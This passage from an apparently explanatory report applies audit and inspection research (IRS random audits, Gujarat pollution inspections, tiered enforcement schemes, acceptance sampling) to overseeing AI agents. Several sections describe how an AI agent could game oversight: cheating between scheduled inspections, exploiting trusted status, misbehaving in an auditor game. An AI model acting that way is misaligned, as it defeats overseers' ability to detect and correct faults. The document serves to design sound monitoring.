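If a bin holds N returns and has chance π of being selected, each return in it has a 120π/N probability of being inspected. Weighting each inspected return by the inverse of its inspection probability gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population. The first 480 returns each have a weight of one because the rule was certain to audit them.

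In the table, bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average. Spread is their standard deviation across the 20 datasets, as a percentage of the truth.

| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
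| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Every rule that targeted most of its audits recovered more than three times as much revenue as random selection. The differences between the targeted rules are small enough to be due to chance. Making 10% of the audits random reduced the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1% and lowered revenue by at most about 5%.

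Larger random shares reduced the recovered tax more, to $38.7 million with 20% random audits and $33.1 million with 40%. These losses are a little smaller than a simple mix of the greedy and random results would suggest. With 40% random audits, for example, such a mix would recover $31.2 million. The losses are smaller probably because the random audits replace the least promising targeted audits first. The random audits may also improve the model's later predictions.

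Separating research audits from operational ones also has a cost. Henderson and colleagues' random forest recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less when they trained it only on the random audits, as the IRS does with DIF, than when they also trained it on the targeted ones. They warn that adding targeted audits to the training data could make biases worse unless the IRS corrects for how it selected them.

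### Why greedy selection did well

Greedy selection recovered the most money, even though it never audits a return in order to learn from it. Henderson and colleagues think it learned by accident. Its predictions were noisy enough that it picked many returns a random sample might have included. The mix of taxpayers and the contents of their returns also changed each year, which brought new kinds of return to the top of the list. The 1,200 random audits in the first two years must also have helped, by giving the model balanced data to start from.

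They doubt that this would hold in a larger population with a larger budget, where greedy selection might not explore enough. In a second test, they used census survey data to predict people's incomes. These data were more stable from year to year, and greedy selection was no longer the best rule. A fixed group of AI agents might also offer little variety, as with agents A and B, where nothing prompted another inspection of the trusted agent.

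The rule that did best on the survey data adds an uncertainty bonus to each prediction. It resembles ranking agents by the upper bound on their failure rate. On the tax data, it recovered $42.4 million and had a bias of 15.3%, so it was no clear improvement on greedy selection. It selected more people with high incomes for audit but did not recover more money from them.

Henderson and colleagues attribute this to the greater variation in results for high earners. The rule could not separate uncertainty due to having too little data on similar returns from uncertainty due to wide variation among those returns. More audits can reduce only the first kind. An AI agent whose tasks vary widely could attract extra inspections for the same reason, unless the overseer measures how much it is still learning from them.

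### Why an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to use

The errors in an unbiased estimate average out over many repetitions, but the IRS gets only one set of audits a year. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 31%, the estimate will be off by more than 31% in about one year in three.

The noise comes from the large weights on low-risk returns. Apart from terms for pairs of returns, a return with unpaid tax r and inspection probability p adds r²(1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total. Suppose 7,000 low-risk returns share a bin that has a 10% chance of being chosen at each of the 120 random picks. About 12 of them will be audited, so each return has an inspection probability of 0.17%, and each audited return represents 583 returns in the estimate. If one of the 12 audits finds $20,000 of unpaid tax, it adds $11.7 million to the estimated total. In the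 2006 data, 10,000 returns had about $23 million of unpaid tax altogether, so one such audit can shift the estimate by about half that amount.

Henderson and colleagues combined bias and spread into one measure of error, which was lowest for the epsilon-greedy model, at 10.5%. It was 13.1% for fully random selection, 21.5% for greedy selection and 34.2% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. The epsilon-greedy model had a lower error than 600 random audits a year because it also learned from earlier years, while the weighted estimates used only the current year's results. More cautious settings for Adaptive Bin Sampling cut its spread to 24.5% and its recovered tax to $40.5 million.

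Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. Outside a simulation, an agency can calculate the spread of a weighted estimate from its own data, but it cannot measure the bias of a model's estimate without random audits to compare it with. An overseer who mainly wants to decide which AI agents to inspect next may do better with a slightly biased model that uses all past results. If the estimate has to convince a regulator or a customer, the guarantee matters more, and the overseer needs enough random inspections to reduce the noise.

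The simulation left out deterrence, which random audits can also provide. It kept the random share fixed over time, although the best share may change as methods of evasion change.

### What random audits reveal and what they miss

GAO used the IRS's random research audits for 2014 and 2015 to estimate that 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business underreported it, by about $13,500 on average. Another 7.5% overreported it. About 1.9 million taxpayers reported losses or no income, and 37% of them had enough income to belong in a higher bracket, sometimes a much higher one. Operational audits could not provide these percentages, because the IRS chooses those returns for looking suspicious.

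Henderson and colleagues also used the random data to compare whom their random forest and a simpler model similar to DIF would audit. The random forest recovered more money and selected people with higher incomes. With operational audits alone, they could not have made a fair comparison, because nobody would know what audits of the unaudited returns would have found.

However, examiners still miss much of the underreporting on returns chosen at random. In the research audits for 2014 to 2016, they found underreporting equivalent to $145 billion in tax a year. The IRS estimates the true figure was $278 billion, which implies a detection rate of about 52%. For unincorporated businesses, the figures were $34 billion and $80 billion, or about 43%.

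The IRS gets the higher figures by comparing examiners. If some examiners consistently find more unreported income than others on similar returns, the agency estimates what the best examiner would have found on all the returns. Its officials acknowledge that the result could be too low or too high. The adjustment misses any kind of evasion that no examiner can detect, and it multiplies any mistakes made by the examiners who report the most.

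Evasion may be especially likely to go undetected among the rich. Henderson and colleagues, citing work by the economist John Guyton and others, caution that research audits may give an inaccurate picture of high earners. Income from partnerships and offshore accounts is especially hard to check. In an IRS pilot, two teams, one from the division that carries out the research audits and one specialising in very wealthy taxpayers, reviewed the returns of people with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally identified different problems from the regular examiners. If the regular examiners never find those problems, the IRS's adjustment will not include them.

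If examiners miss evasion in a return, the return enters the DIF data as honest, and formulas fitted to that data give similar returns a good score. More random audits by the same examiners would only make the IRS more confident in the wrong score. Self-confirming trust can therefore survive even when every return has a chance of inspection, because the ratings don't reflect evasion that examiners miss.

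IRS officials told GAO that they cannot easily test the adjustment in the field because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. An overseer of AI agents, however, can have two reviewers inspect the same work independently.

### A smaller random sample

The research sample shrank from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, which the IRS attributed to declining resources. It was 1,500 for 2020, and in 2024 officials expected it to stay at 4,000 a year.

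The IRS also changed how it chooses the sample, beginning with a pilot on 2019 returns. AI models predict how likely each return is to be wrong and how much tax is at stake. The IRS then draws two samples. For the first, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of noncompliance that are new or that research audits have not found recently, then draws 1,500 at random from these groups, so every return has some chance of selection. For the second, it takes 2,500 of the remaining returns that are more likely to lead to a large change in tax.

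Only the sample of 1,500 acts as a floor under each return's chance of audit. Across 143 million returns, the average chance of selection is about one in 95,000, roughly a tenth of what it was in 2014. In simple random sampling, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a cut from 14,000 to 1,500 would roughly triple it. Drawing more returns from areas where information is lacking may offset part of this, but IRS officials expect the tax gap estimate to become less certain overall. Estimates for particular groups lose more precision. The old sample included over 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers, while the new one has included fewer than 500 a year.

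To compensate, the IRS is looking for ways to combine research audits with operational ones. Its estimates would then depend partly on its past choices of which returns to audit. Weighting cannot fully correct for those choices, since some low-scoring returns may have had no chance of selection. Henderson and colleagues' results suggest that a model could usefully combine the two kinds of audit as long as some audits remain random, but that its estimates could be badly off if none do.

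The IRS adopted the new sampling method before finishing its evaluation. Updates to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) report that the IRS had documented most of the process by August 2025. But work on a procedure for validating the models was on hold in May 2025 because of competing priorities. The IRS's research division has also lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

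Results from the random sample also take years to arrive. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. It projected a $688 billion tax gap for 2021 by generally assuming that people complied at the same rates as in those earlier years, so the projection would not reflect any change in compliance since then.

Operational audits have declined too. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) reports that 17,047 employees, about 17% of the workforce, left the IRS in 2025 through resignation and early-retirement programmes. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026), summarising a report by the Treasury's inspector general, says the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff. The IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year, and audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

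Taxgirl (2026) reports that the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. The division's taxpayers include the unincorporated businesses for which the IRS estimates a low detection rate. Its examiners also carry out the research audits, so staff shortages could affect both the random sample and the targeted one.

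Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Most of this money comes from balances the IRS already knows people owe, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* (Reuters, in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald). An agency that judged its oversight by total revenue would therefore see little sign that it was checking fewer returns.

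The IRS is relying more on AI. It listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, although most were still in development. Money (2026) reports that the IRS plans to pursue unpaid tax with more AI and fewer human auditors. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) was still urging the IRS to evaluate the models that select high-income returns for audit. To measure how much unpaid tax such models miss, the IRS would have to audit some of the returns they rate as safe, but it now audits far fewer of those at random than it did ten years ago.

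## Pollution inspections in Gujarat: a randomly assigned minimum

Random tax audits cost the IRS some revenue but help it find errors in its ratings. The strongest field evidence against this trade-off comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a pollution regulator added many random inspections and gained very little from them.

### Twice as many inspections

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board makes plants install equipment that cleans their smoke and waste water, then sends inspectors to check that the plants run it. The board is short of staff. In 2008, the plants that later took part in the experiment averaged about 1.2 inspections each, and about 40% had fewer than the rules prescribed.

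*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the board on 960 plants. The researchers picked 480 plants at random for extra visits, which roughly doubled those plants' inspection rate and brought it closer to the prescribed minimum. The other 480 got only the visits the board chose to make. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from. At the end of the experiment, a survey team took its own pollution readings.

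Their *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that 61.4% of the survey's readings were within the legal limit without extra inspections. Extra inspections raised this share by 3.7 percentage points (standard error 2.1). Both figures are for plants outside a parallel experiment on private auditors. Average pollution barely changed, and the rise in compliance came from plants close to the limit. The share of readings below twice the limit rose by 1.4 points and the share below five times the limit by 0.3, but neither rise is distinguishable from zero.

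### Why the extra visits achieved so little

Duflo and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that running the pollution-control equipment cuts a plant's pollution by about half. The board can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, but it rarely does. In the year before the experiment, 34% of the control plants had at least one reading above the limit, while the board issued fewer than eight closure orders per 100 plants. In about 70% of cases where a reading was more than five times the limit, the board's next step was to leave the plant alone.

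The extra inspections found many more plants above the limit or above twice the limit, but no more above five or ten times the limit, because the board was already visiting those often. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the same economists' summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, concludes that a plant picked at random would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. It compares the board to a police force that impounds the car of one speeding driver in a hundred, so only people driving at 100 miles per hour have anything to fear.

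Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing well which plants to inspect. In the model, the board sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and uses it to decide where to send inspectors. They estimate that the board concentrates its inspections on the plants it expects to be dirtiest, which may get ten a year, while half of all plants get less than one. In simulations, the inspections the board assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

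At that ratio, an overseer who switched a tenth of the inspections from targeted to random would lose about 7% of the reduction in pollution, or somewhat less if the targeted visits given up were the least productive ones. The loss of revenue in Henderson and colleagues' tax simulation is similar. The threefold advantage depends on the model, because no group of plants in the experiment had only random inspections. The random visits were added to the board's own.

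The board did this well with very little information. Duflo and colleagues' estimates imply that its signal captured under 2% of the variation in pollution that remained after allowing for region and a few other known characteristics. A weak signal is still useful if it helps pick out extreme cases and only those lead to penalties.

In further simulations, Duflo and colleagues varied how much of the variation the regulator could see, from 15% to 60%. The less it could see, the more it benefited from concentrating inspections on the plants that looked dirtiest. A better-informed regulator could spread its visits to reach plants that were moderately dirty but cheap to clean up. By this logic, an overseer who knows little should target more sharply, which is the opposite of what a random audit floor does. The logic holds because inspections in the model only reduce pollution and never improve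 the regulator's signal, so the regulator gains nothing by visiting a plant to learn about it.

### A signal that did not depend on inspections

The board never received the survey readings, yet over the next year it made more visits to the control plants that the survey had found to be dirtier. The average was 1.4 inspections, and plants above five times the limit got 0.67 more than plants within it. Each step up a scale of pollution bands was associated with 0.17 more inspections, though this estimate is less certain. Adjusting for the board's own latest readings did not change it. Inspectors were therefore responding to something other than their past measurements. Duflo and colleagues do not identify it, but visible smoke, smells and neighbours' complaints are plausible candidates.

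Whatever that information was, it could reach the board without an inspection. If a plant with a clean record began to pollute more, the board had some chance of hearing about it and sending an inspector. The board could therefore correct misplaced trust in a plant without a random inspection, so the experiment could not show how much a random audit floor would help an overseer whose ratings come only from past inspections. Duflo and colleagues also did not measure whether results from the random visits improved the board's later choices.

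Like the board, an overseer of AI agents who hears of most faults through complaints loses little by skipping random inspections. To check whether outside signals are that informative, the overseer can copy the survey. For a limited time, one team inspects a random sample of work from all agents and hides the results from whoever allocates the regular inspections. If the regular inspections then move towards the agents that did badly in the hidden sample, the overseer has a useful outside signal. If they don't, the ratings are based on old evidence.

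### When the chance of inspection deters

An inspection deters only if the inspector might recognise the misconduct, so the condition for deterrence has to include the detection rate. A party that weighs gains against losses will comply if

p · d · F ≥ g

where p is the inspection probability, d the detection rate, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating. In Gujarat, the experiment doubled p. But F was close to zero for any plant that was not among the dirtiest, so doubling p left the product close to zero.

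Other evidence suggests that the effect of inspections depends on their consequences. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied enforcement of water pollution rules in the United States and found that one more inspection had a small effect compared with one more fine. A fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year, because other firms took notice. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

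Random checks had better results in the parallel experiment in Gujarat. Firms had been hiring and paying their own environmental auditors, who tended to report that their clients complied. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-checked a random sample of their work on site. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, false reports of compliance fell by 80% and firms polluted less. The trial made all three changes at once, so it does not show how much the random re-checks contributed.

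A larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of detection. Moffett, Bohara and Gawande (2004), in *Governance and Performance*, give the standard rule that the fine for an oil spill should equal the sum of the damage and the cleanup costs, divided by the probability of detection. If damage and cleanup costs total $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine should be $20 million. Actual fines are far lower. American law limits a shipowner's liability unless the accident involved negligence.

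When F has a ceiling, the condition gives a minimum for p. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who may make false claims to an agency. A false claim that pays b, with an audit probability of p and a penalty of f, is worth b − p·f on average. The agency has to audit a share b/f of such claims to reduce that value to zero. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their turnover from the illegal exports, so a 10% to 20% chance of detection would cancel the proceeds on average. A driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, a 4.8% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain from evading a $5 toll, but a $20 toll needs 16.7%.

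A minimum level of oversight meant to deter cheating should therefore rise with what an agent could gain by cheating on the task. A single minimum for every task will be wastefully high for trivial work or too low for work where that gain is large.

Penalties also affect the inspector. In Agarwal and colleagues' game between an AI model and an auditor, both follow their own rewards. The one point at which neither gains by changing course has the auditor checking with probability g/L, where L is what the model loses by being caught. The model behaves well with probability

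(catch − cost) / (catch + false alarm)

where "catch" is the auditor's reward for finding misconduct, "cost" the price of an audit and "false alarm" the penalty for accusing a model that behaved well. If these are 10, 1 and 2, the model behaves well 75% of the time. L does not appear in this formula. Doubling it halves the number of audits and leaves the amount of misconduct unchanged. One way out is to commit to an audit probability in advance, as the agency does in Das and colleagues' model. A fixed floor has this advantage over an inspector's judgement, because it does not fall when misconduct becomes rare.

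### Light and heavy inspection

American firms often comply with environmental rules even though the expected penalty for a violation is smaller than the cost of complying. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation that uses the firm's record. (According to a rival explanation in *Regulatory Dealing*, the regulator overlooks some violations to win compliance elsewhere.)

Harrington's regulator keeps two groups of firms, one under light inspection and one under heavy inspection. If an inspector catches a firm cheating in the light group, the regulator moves it to the heavy group. If an inspector finds a firm in the heavy group complying, the firm has a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme in a laboratory with these numbers:

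| | Light group | Heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection probability per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Result of an inspection | Violators move to the heavy group | Compliant firms return with 90% probability |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period, and after each period the game has a 90% chance of continuing. In the heavy group, cheating brings an expected fine of 150. A firm that considered only the current period would cheat, because 150 is less than 200.

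But compliance also gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to the light group, where it can cheat at an expected cost of only 10 per period. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, being in the light group is worth 277 more than being in the heavy group. The prospect of returning is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. This lowers the effective cost of complying to 88, well under the expected fine. Economists use the term *leverage* for the extra compliance beyond what the fine alone could achieve.

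In general, a firm in the heavy group complies if its cost is no more than

p₂F₂ + βp₂u(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − β + βp₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the inspection probabilities in the light and heavy groups, F₁ and F₂ the fines, u the chance that a firm found complying returns to the light group, and β the chance that the game continues. With the numbers above, the limit is about 353. If u is only 10%, the limit falls to about 173, and a firm with a cost of 200 cheats in both groups.

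Firms in the light group, however, comply only if their cost of complying is no more than p₁F₁, which is 10 in this example. The threat of demotion doesn't raise that limit, because a demoted firm loses only the chance to cheat at a lower expected fine, and a firm that planned never to cheat would lose nothing. So firms with middling costs comply only when they are outside the light group.

In the long run, such firms spend a fraction p₁/(p₁ + p₂u) of their time in the heavy group. Here that fraction is 31%, so 31% of them are complying at any time, and their average inspection probability is 29%. If the regulator inspected every firm with 29% probability and charged the higher fine, the expected fine would be 88 and none of these firms would comply. It would have to inspect two thirds of firms every period to make cheating unprofitable for all of them.

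### As light inspection approaches zero

The table shows what happens as the regulator inspects the light group less and keeps everything else the same. The last two columns are for firms whose cost of compliance is 200.

| Inspection probability in light group | Highest cost at which firms comply in heavy group | Share of firms complying | Average inspection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 353 | 31% | 29% |
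| 10% | 459 | 18% | 17% |
| 5% | 562 | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 705 | 2% | 2% |
| 0% | 758 | 0% | 0% |

As inspections of the light group become rarer, firms in the heavy group have a stronger incentive to comply, because returning to the light group lets them cheat for longer. But fewer firms remain in the heavy group. If inspections of the light group stop altogether, every firm eventually earns its way into that group and then cheats permanently. The regulator would see every firm in the light group and no violations on file, so its trust would be self-confirming even as firms deliberately exploited it.

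Demotion can deter firms in the light group if they lose something besides the chance to cheat. A supplier of AI agents, for example, might lose customers when its agents lose their trusted status. If it would lose 2,000 and cheating gains it 200, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. At a 1% chance, the loss would have to be 20,000. Any finite loss will fail to deter cheating if inspections are rare enough.

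People respond to the scheme less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan paid 114 students to make 61 choices each under seven combinations of costs and rules. Cheating became more common as compliance grew more expensive and as the chance of returning to the light group fell. In the case worked through above, the model predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the heavy group, but the students complied 11% and 63% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by assuming that people usually pick the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes. The extra compliance in the light group and the shortfall in the heavy group happen to roughly cancel out, so if students kept behaving this way, about 31% of choices would be compliant, the same as in theory. Language models may respond differently from both the theory and the students, so an overseer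 would have to test them.

### Moving agents into close inspection at random

If most firms in the light group cheat anyway, the main effect of inspecting them is to move them into the heavy group. In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) proposed moving firms there at random instead. Firms still leave the heavy group only when an inspection finds them complying, but the light group needs no inspections.

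In the example, randomly moving 20% of the light group into the heavy group each period would keep the heavy group at 31% of firms, and those firms would still have reason to comply. The average inspection probability would fall from 29% to 15%. A laboratory comparison by Clark and others, which Cason and Gangadharan describe, found a smaller saving.

Random transfer also helps an overseer who is worried about stale ratings. Every trusted agent eventually goes through a period of close inspection, whatever its record, so the scheme works like a random audit floor with the audits grouped into blocks. The overseer learns more about an agent's current failure rate from 20 inspections in one month than from 20 spread over two years, during which the agent may have changed. But the overseer learns nothing about the agent between blocks.

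Both schemes depend on assumptions that may fail. Harrington's model assumes that the regulator knows each firm's compliance cost, and in its cheapest version firms in the light group pay no fine. According to Moffett and colleagues, Raymond showed that this can backfire when costs vary and the regulator doesn't know them. If many firms can comply cheaply, removing the fine encourages even those firms to cheat. In the example, raising the light group's fine from 50 to 300 would raise the expected fine from 10 to 60, so every firm with a compliance cost below 60 would comply.

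A model by Greenberg greatly reduces cheating by adding a third group, for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period. A system that rates AI agents therefore needs to let them recover from the worst rating.

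Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The United States Coast Guard sorts vessels into a low-risk group that it checks less often and a high-risk group that it checks regularly. Moffett and colleagues cite a study by Viladrich-Grau and Groves that found the policy cheaper and effective. In their study of thousands of tank barges, Moffett and colleagues found that violations on board predicted later pollution well. Effective targeting should have weakened that link, so they conclude that the Coast Guard was not yet targeting fully.

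### Random or scheduled

An overseer who can inspect an agent once every ten weeks on average can either follow a fixed schedule or inspect at random, with a 10% chance each week.

If inspections come every tenth week, an agent that knows the schedule can cheat for nine weeks and behave in the tenth. If they are random, it faces a 10% chance of inspection every week, so a penalty of ten times the gain removes the expected profit from cheating. Random timing is therefore better against anyone who would change their behaviour for a scheduled inspection.

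Scheduled inspections are better than randomly timed ones for catching drift, such as failures that begin after a software update, because the timing of these failures doesn't depend on when the next inspection is due. With a schedule, the next inspection comes within ten weeks of the change, and after about five on average. With random timing, the average wait is ten weeks, and there is a 12% chance that it will exceed twenty.

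The overseer can also combine the two. It could give each agent a 5% chance of inspection each week, and always inspect an agent that reaches its thirteenth week without one, for about the same budget. No agent would go longer than thirteen weeks without an inspection, and every week would carry some chance of one. But the lowest weekly chance is half what it was under purely random timing, so the penalty has to be twice as large to deter.

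An inspection schedule is much harder to exploit if each inspection can reveal what happened before it. Inspectors in Gujarat had to judge a year's pollution from a couple of visits of about thirty minutes each, which is why Duflo and colleagues recommend sensors that report continuously. Cason and Gangadharan summarise an experiment by Alm and others in which people caught cheating on their taxes could have either their earlier or their later returns audited. Auditing later returns worked less well, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. This did not protect them when the audits covered earlier returns. Emissions disperse, so a pollution inspector usually cannot measure past emissions. An AI agent's actions can be logged, so an overseer who keeps complete logs can inspect last month's work on any date.

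According to Moffett and colleagues, Cohen found in 1987 that the Coast Guard's random port patrols and its monitoring of oil transfers reduced oil spills, while its routine inspections had no significant effect on the size of spills. Later studies mostly agreed. These results suggest that random timing helps, but they don't settle the question, because patrols look for spills while routine inspections check equipment, and that difference may explain the results instead.

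### The riskiest plant and the most useful inspection

An overseer can use ratings to estimate who is most likely to fail, but reducing failures also requires knowing where an inspection will change behaviour. In Duflo and colleagues' model, a dirty plant has more pollution to remove, which is a reason to inspect it. But plants also differ in what it costs them to run their pollution-control equipment, so a regulator that visits only the dirtiest will miss others that would cut pollution at little cost.

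Suppose running the equipment halves a plant's pollution. One plant emits eight times the limit and has a 10% chance of switching its equipment on after an inspection. Another emits three times the limit and has a 40% chance. On average, an inspection cuts pollution by 0.4 times the limit at the first plant and 0.6 times the limit at the second, even though the first plant pollutes more.

Hanna and Oliva (2010) found such differences among American plants. Emissions fell by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act, and they fell more in industries where reducing pollution is cheap. Similarly, the benefit of inspecting an AI agent depends on whether anyone can fix the problems found. An agent that fails often because its task is beyond the underlying model may keep failing however often the overseer checks it. Another may fail less often, but because of one wrong instruction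 that a single inspection would reveal. The second agent gains more from inspection because the instruction can be corrected, but the first still needs checks that stop faulty work from getting through.

Past records are a poor guide to which agents improve, because overseers choose whom to inspect. Coast Guard inspections appeared to prevent pollution when Moffett and colleagues treated them as unrelated to earlier spills, but the result reversed once they accounted for inspectors going where spills had happened.

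Choosing at random among the agents with bad ratings avoids this problem. If 40 agents qualify for extra inspections and the budget covers 20, the overseer can pick the 20 at random and compare later failures in the two halves. The overseer gives up little by doing this, since every inspection still goes to an agent that looks risky. With so few agents, one round would reveal only a large effect, so the overseer would have to repeat the draw and pool the results. The comparison shows what inspections achieve among agents with bad ratings, but it does not test the good ratings.

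## Factory sampling: written rules for earning and losing lighter inspection

Under a long-standing factory practice, a producer with a clean record earns lighter inspection, but inspectors keep checking some of its output to test whether the good rating still holds. Written rules set out when the producer loses lighter inspection.

### Judging a batch by a sample

*Acceptance sampling* means deciding whether to accept a batch of goods, called a *lot*, after inspecting only part of it. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to protect the buyer in this way with as little inspection as possible. The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the lot if at most c of them are faulty, where c is the *acceptance number*. If a share p of a large lot is faulty, the chance of accepting it is

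P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c

Each term is the probability of finding exactly k faulty items. Plotted against p, the formula gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. These are some points on the curve for a sample of 50 and an acceptance number of 1:

| True fault rate | Chance of accepting the lot |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
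| 10% | 3% |

Inspectors use the sample to judge the whole lot, and most of the faults in a bad lot are in units they didn't sample. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) therefore allowed a supplier to resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit.

### Dodge's plan for continuous production

Some production lines turn out items one at a time, with no natural lots. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories proposed a plan for them in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*:

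1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of faults.
2. From then on, inspect only a random fraction f of the items.
3. After finding a fault, go back to step 1.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the mathematics. If each item has the same probability p of being faulty, independently of the others, a stretch of full inspection lasts on average

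u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i)

items, and a stretch of sampling lasts v = 1/(fp) items. The inspector checks all of the first stretch and a fraction f of the second, so the share inspected in the long run is (u + fv)/(u + v). This simplifies to

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With i = 50, f = 0.1 and a fault rate of 1%, full inspection lasts 65 items on average and sampling lasts 1,000, so the inspector checks 15.5% of the output. At a fault rate of 5%, full inspection lasts 240 items on average and sampling lasts 200, so the inspector checks 59%. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors correct every fault they find.

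| Fault rate before inspection | Share inspected | Fault rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

Inspection increases automatically when quality falls. The fault rate after inspection never exceeds about 2.2%, because a worse producer spends most of its time under full inspection. The rules work even if nobody knows p.

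Agents A and B from the opening example both fail 4% of their tasks, so under this plan each would have 46% of its work inspected in the long run. A could still earn lighter inspection through a lucky run of 50 clean tasks. But the overseer would find a fault after another 250 tasks on average, and A would return to full inspection.

The fraction of items inspected, f, determines how many faults escape when a producer's good rating is mistaken. With f at 10%, each faulty item has a one in ten chance of inspection, so on average nine faults escape before the inspector finds one. With f at 1%, the average is 99. These averages are the same whether 2% or 50% of the producer's items are faulty, although the faults take longer to accumulate at 2%.

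Lieberman and Solomon proposed a version in 1955 that keeps lowering the fraction of items inspected as the clean record grows. If the fractions are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, inspectors at the lowest level miss an average of 999 faults before finding one, and that finding moves the producer up only one level. Without a minimum fraction, such a plan approaches self-confirming trust. A later variant returns the producer directly to full inspection when a fault is found.

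### How much one fault should count

Returning to full inspection after a single fault is disruptive. A producer with a 1% fault rate returns to it about once every 1,065 items. Dodge and Torrey relaxed the rule in 1951, so that inspectors resume full inspection only if they find a second fault soon after the first. Because this gave too little protection against a sudden decline in quality, they also proposed a version in which inspectors check the next four items after any fault they find while sampling, and resume full inspection if one of the four is faulty.

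Belyaev made the rule stricter in 1975. Each fault found during full inspection adds i items to the backlog still to be inspected, and each item inspected removes one. If i is 50, a producer that fails more than 2% of the time adds to the backlog faster than inspection reduces it, and eventually stays under full inspection permanently. This stops bad producers from getting lighter inspection through repeated luck, but a producer that improves after a long bad record must first clear a large backlog.

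Another objection to sampling is economic. Hryniewicz reports that if a producer's fault rate never changes and costs are proportional to the number of items, the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing. The break-even fault rate is c/(s − r), where c here is the cost of an inspection, s the cost of letting a fault through, and r the cost of repairing one. Lijo's threshold of 0.85% follows from the same formula.

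Once the overseer knows that an agent is below this rate, further random inspections are worthwhile only if the agent might change. In Anscombe's cost model, the best fraction to inspect is smaller for processes that usually run longer before deteriorating. An agent whose underlying model changes every month therefore needs a higher minimum inspection fraction than one that has stayed the same for a year.

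### Switching rules for lots

The main international standard for sampling lots is ISO 2859-1, which descends from an American military standard, as Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, recounts. It also applies to records and administrative procedures, which are closer to the work of AI agents than machine parts are. Inspection starts at a normal level and can become tightened or reduced. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these conditions:

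| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | The producer's switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot |
| Tightened to discontinued | Inspectors reject five lots during tightened inspection |

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds *skip-lot sampling*, in which inspectors accept some lots without looking at them. A separate part of the series, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), already offered this to suppliers with high-quality products and effective quality controls of their own. Inspectors skip lots at random, with a set probability. The new edition requires both the producer and the product to qualify, and both parts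 provide for disqualification.

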